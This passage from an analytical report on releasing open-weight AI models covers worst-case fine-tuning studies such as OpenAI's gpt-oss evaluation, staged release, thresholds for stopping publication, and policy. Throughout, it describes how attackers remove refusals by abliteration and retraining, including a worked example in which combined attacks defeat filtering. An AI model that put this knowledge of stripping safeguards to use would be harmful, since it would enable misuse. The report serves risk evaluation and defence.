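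Measuring throughout an attack is a good way to estimate how much effort the attack takes, and multiplying safety by capability at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one step and capable at another. But the score also favours models with little knowledge of biology to begin with, whether or not anyone defended them. It also depends on the attack, and Dahlgren and Muhamed used only one learning rate. A developer who uses this score should therefore calculate it for several learning rates and report the lowest value, along with the full curves for safety and capability.

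## Choosing defences and deciding on release

Test results don't settle whether a developer should publish a model. No defence has reliably stopped an attacker who is willing to retrain the weights, so a developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals. The decisions then come in roughly this order:

1. Estimate how dangerous the model would be if it never refused.
2. Decide whether to host it, open it in stages or publish the weights.
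3. Choose defences for the dangers that remain.
4. Write down, before the final tests, which results would stop publication.
5. Plan for the altered copies that people will make.

Filtering is an exception to the order, because a developer has to choose it before training starts.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated a model's danger by reporting how often it refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this measures only the released version, while an attacker can use any version they can make from it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they tried to find out how much harm an altered copy could do.

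OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build an equal one from scratch. Acting as this attacker, OpenAI first trained the model to comply. The model then refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. OpenAI next trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in computer security. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

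Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of other open models and of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In separate biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1. In computer security, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too soon.

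They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what people could already download, without significantly advancing it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The study by Wallace and colleagues measures the right thing, but it could overstate or understate the risk of releasing gpt-oss. They didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. However, their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better attacker might make gpt-oss more dangerous than they did.

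The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 ran on OpenAI's own servers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, since nobody can restrict who uses it or how. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models.

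METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table shows eight, and METR counts one more, which it had marked as urgent, as partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

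### What developers claim in 2026

Thinking Machines ran a similar study before it released its Inkling models in July 2026, according to its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It trained versions that comply with harmful requests and found that they offered no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open models offer. Four outside organisations also tested the models. The post reports these conclusions without scores, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarks that the model card is much shorter than he has come to expect from American labs.

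Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines bases its case for release on tamper resistance. Thinking Machines states that a developer can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model, and both companies tested what their models could do with refusals removed. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, similarly write that current safeguards typically fail against the range of changes a downloader can make. These statements fit the evidence on defences fairly well. A developer who claims stronger protection in 2026 should have unusually strong tests to support the claim.

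### What is already available

How much a release adds to the danger depends on what attackers can already download. Let $a_{\text{new}}$ be the new model's ability to help with some kind of harm once its safeguards are gone, and $a_{\text{old}}$ the ability of the best model already available. The release adds roughly

$$\max(0,\; a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}).$$

If attackers already have an old model that scores 50, releasing a new one that scores 45 adds nothing to what they can do. A defence that lowered the new model's score to 20 would make no difference, because attackers would use the old model. For the same reason, protecting a model achieves nothing if the developer has already published an unprotected version.

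The formula does not account for convenience, so Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities more accessible.

Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone. Suppose the best open model scores 40, a score above 50 would be unacceptable, and each new release scores 2 points more than the last. The sixth release crosses the limit, although it adds no more risk than the first did. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A developer who looks only at the added risk therefore lets the least careful competitor set the standard, so the decision also needs a fixed limit.

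### Hosting, stages or publication

A developer who hosts a model can still release its weights later, but can't recall them once they are public. A defence built into released weights therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the chance of someone breaking it were, for example, 30% each year, the defence would have a probability of $0.7^3$, or about 34%, of surviving three years. The developer could publish a stronger version after a break, but attackers would still have the weaker one.

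Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered copies, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as hosting, staged release or access for vetted researchers. In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit on unacceptable harm, and the developer suspends the release.

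The yellow zone is the awkward one because its restrictions stop working once the weights are public. A staged release should therefore end in publication only if new evidence, or better defences in the outside world, would put the model in the green zone. Thinking Machines similarly treats full release as one possible outcome. It suggests starting with selected defenders, who can use the model to find and patch weaknesses, then letting vetted groups fine-tune or study it, and then giving the public monitored access. The company sells a fine-tuning service, so it has an interest in the middle stage, though a provider does keep more control at that stage than after the weights are downloaded.

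Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the model's potential for misuse. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. By September 2026, SC Media reports, a company called Abliteration.ai was offering the public a version with the safeguards removed. The staged release gave defenders a head start but did not make the refusals last longer.

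*Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, suggests that in future some models' weights might be given only to verified users, and only for approved uses. Far fewer people would then be able to tamper with a model. However, every user would have to keep the weights secure, since a single leak would turn it into an ordinary open-weight model.

### Which defences, and what would stop release

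The choice of defence depends on the danger. For dangerous specialised knowledge, such as hazardous biology, filtering the training data is the best-supported choice if the filter is thorough. OpenAI used only about half of several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction.

Developers have to rely on refusals to prevent fraud, harassment and other harms that need little special knowledge. INSEP has the best record of protecting refusals against abliteration, though not against retraining. Developers who combine defences have to test the finished combination, since one defence may weaken another, as SEAM weakened ART.

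The developer should set the stopping rule before seeing the results, when there is less temptation to explain away a bad score. METR thinks it best to publish thresholds and keep them the same across releases. As a compromise, a developer could send outside reviewers any changes to the thresholds before the evaluation starts. The rule should also allow for measurement error, which was several points on some of the tests of gpt-oss. If the limit is 55 and a model scores 52, give or take 5, the developer hasn't shown that the model is below the limit.

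The rule should also include tamper tests. Almost every open model will fail some of them, so failure alone isn't a reason to withhold a harmless model, but it is a reason to withdraw any claim that the model resists tampering. If a model that fails is also highly capable in a dangerous field, its refusals can't count in favour of release, and the right choice may be a controlled release or no release.

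Developers should publish the results of trying to abliterate their own models, in enough detail for others to judge the effort but not to copy it. They would lose very little by doing so, since an outsider can abliterate a new model within hours. Customers and governments could also compare the results across models, which they can't do when a developer says only that it tested its model "for safety".

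### Two releases compared

Suppose one company has a small general assistant that runs on a laptop, and another has a large model that is unusually strong in biology. Both use the same test of practical help with dangerous biology, scored from 0 to 100, and both have set a limit of 55. The best model already available for download scores 45 after a determined attacker has worked on it. These numbers are invented.

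| Decision | Small assistant | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Score with refusals removed | 18 | 68 |
| Highest score after retraining and with research papers supplied | 22 | 74 |
| Added risk in biology | None | Large |
| Form of release | Publish the weights | Host for verified researchers, with filters and monitoring |
| Filtering | Optional in biology | Train a second, filtered version and test it for publication |
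| Defence of refusals | INSEP or similar, if harmless requests don't suffer | Useful on the hosted service, but no argument for publication |
| Result that stops publication | Any severe danger above the limit or clearly above existing models | Any attack that could take the score above 55 |
| After release | Watch popular altered copies; improve the next version | Watch accounts; patch or withdraw the model if necessary |

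The small assistant is easy to approve for biology, but its most likely misuse is fraud. Someone could abliterate it and use it to write fraudulent messages on a private machine that no provider can monitor. If equally good models are already available, withholding this one would hardly hinder them. The company can still add a defence that makes a standard tool less likely to produce a fluent, compliant copy. The defence wouldn't be worth adding if it made the assistant refuse twice as many harmless questions, because honest users would face those refusals every day and a fraudster could pick another model.

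For the biology model, suppose the filtered version scores 35 as trained, 44 after an attacker retrains it on biology papers, and 49 when it can consult such papers. All three scores are below 55. With retraining and papers together, it scores 58, so the filtered version should not be released either. A company that tested the two attacks only separately would have missed this result. O'Brien and colleagues found that the combination defeated every defence they tried.

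Adding INSEP to it wouldn't change that verdict. INSEP might keep the model refusing after abliteration, but the attacker in this example is already retraining the weights. The company could try a stricter filter, publish a smaller model, or keep both versions on its servers and review the decision when biological defences, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, improve.

The decision becomes harder if a competitor then publishes a model that scores 60. The filtered version would add nothing by the formula above, and the company would be under commercial pressure to publish too. Its fixed limit still rules out publication. Some people will find that pointless, and in this case they may be right, but a limit that rises whenever a competitor exceeds it won't restrain anyone.

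### Dealing with altered copies

After publication, a developer can still look for altered copies on public platforms, test the popular ones and use the results when planning the next release. Researchers are working on ways to mark a model's weights or infer which original a copy came from. Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat these methods with some effort, though the methods make anonymous misuse harder.

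Platforms decide which copies of a model are easy to find. WXXI News reports that, according to the International AI Safety Report, platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A platform can ban models built for that purpose without removing others. An abliterated general model is harder to judge, because security testers and criminals may both want to use it.

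Removing abliterated models from hosting platforms also has limited effect. People who upload altered copies often leave out the original licence's restrictions. Weidmann, whose tool automates abliteration, told NPR that he is working to keep it available in case platforms take abliterated models down. Bans would probably deter casual users but few determined ones.

Inference providers, companies that run models for paying customers, can restore the controls of a hosted service when they host an abliterated model. These controls matter most for the largest models. Few people own the hardware to run a model like Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, but anyone with an account could use an abliterated version if a provider offered one.

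It would therefore be reasonable to require providers to verify customers before giving them a capable model without refusals, and to act on signs of planned violence or attacks on outside systems. The rule wouldn't cover small models run on private computers, and providers could move to countries without it. But it would cover the models whose misuse could do the most damage, and it could be enforced through the providers.

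### The case for models that never refuse

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully replace. Hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and communities can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Much of the research on safeguards also depends on open weights. Arditi and colleagues, for example, could find and remove the refusal direction because they had access to them. Tse and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's judgement that such benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing weights.

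The narrower case for removing refusals altogether is that security staff need to imitate attackers, and ordinary models may refuse to help. Abliteration.ai offers its service for this purpose. Its co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Customers can add a moderation layer with their own rules. Some security firms find these models valuable for advanced attack simulations, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

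Weidmann's broader argument is about power. He objects that a handful of companies decide what AI may say, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their position permanently. This is a serious argument against leaving all capable models in a few companies' hands. It is a less convincing argument for removing every restriction from every model, because some of the people who gain access would use it against others who are also powerless.

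Critics of abliterated models worry about their effect on users as well as the information they reveal. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares the models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some of them respond to bomb-making requests with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards violence.

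The two sides disagree less about hosted services than their language suggests. A security tester with a contract loses little by proving who they are, and a service that checks identities could meet most of the professional need. Abliteration.ai had not introduced robust identity checks when SC Media described it, and that is a better target for criticism than the service's existence.

### Laws and bills

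In the European Union, according to Tse and colleagues, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). Abliteration barely alters what a model can do, so it would count only if regulators decided that removing refusals significantly increases systemic risk. Even then, they would have to identify whoever made the copy. The original developer is easier to reach, and providers of open models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

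President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tells US agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Two bills would go further, according to a November 2026 report by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers of covered models to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations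 before deployment.

For open-weight models, the review before first release is more useful than the review of a "substantial modification". It is unclear from MeriTalk's account whether abliteration would count as one, and an anonymous uploader is unlikely to ask the agency for a review anyway.

The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would ban open-weight models developed in China from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The ban is based on country of origin, so it would cover a well-defended Chinese model but not an abliterated American one. Both bills had gone to House committees.

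China's own guidance deals with open models more directly. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, calls on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell downloaders about the risks and their security responsibilities. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harm from altered models, and none of these measures clearly assigns that responsibility.
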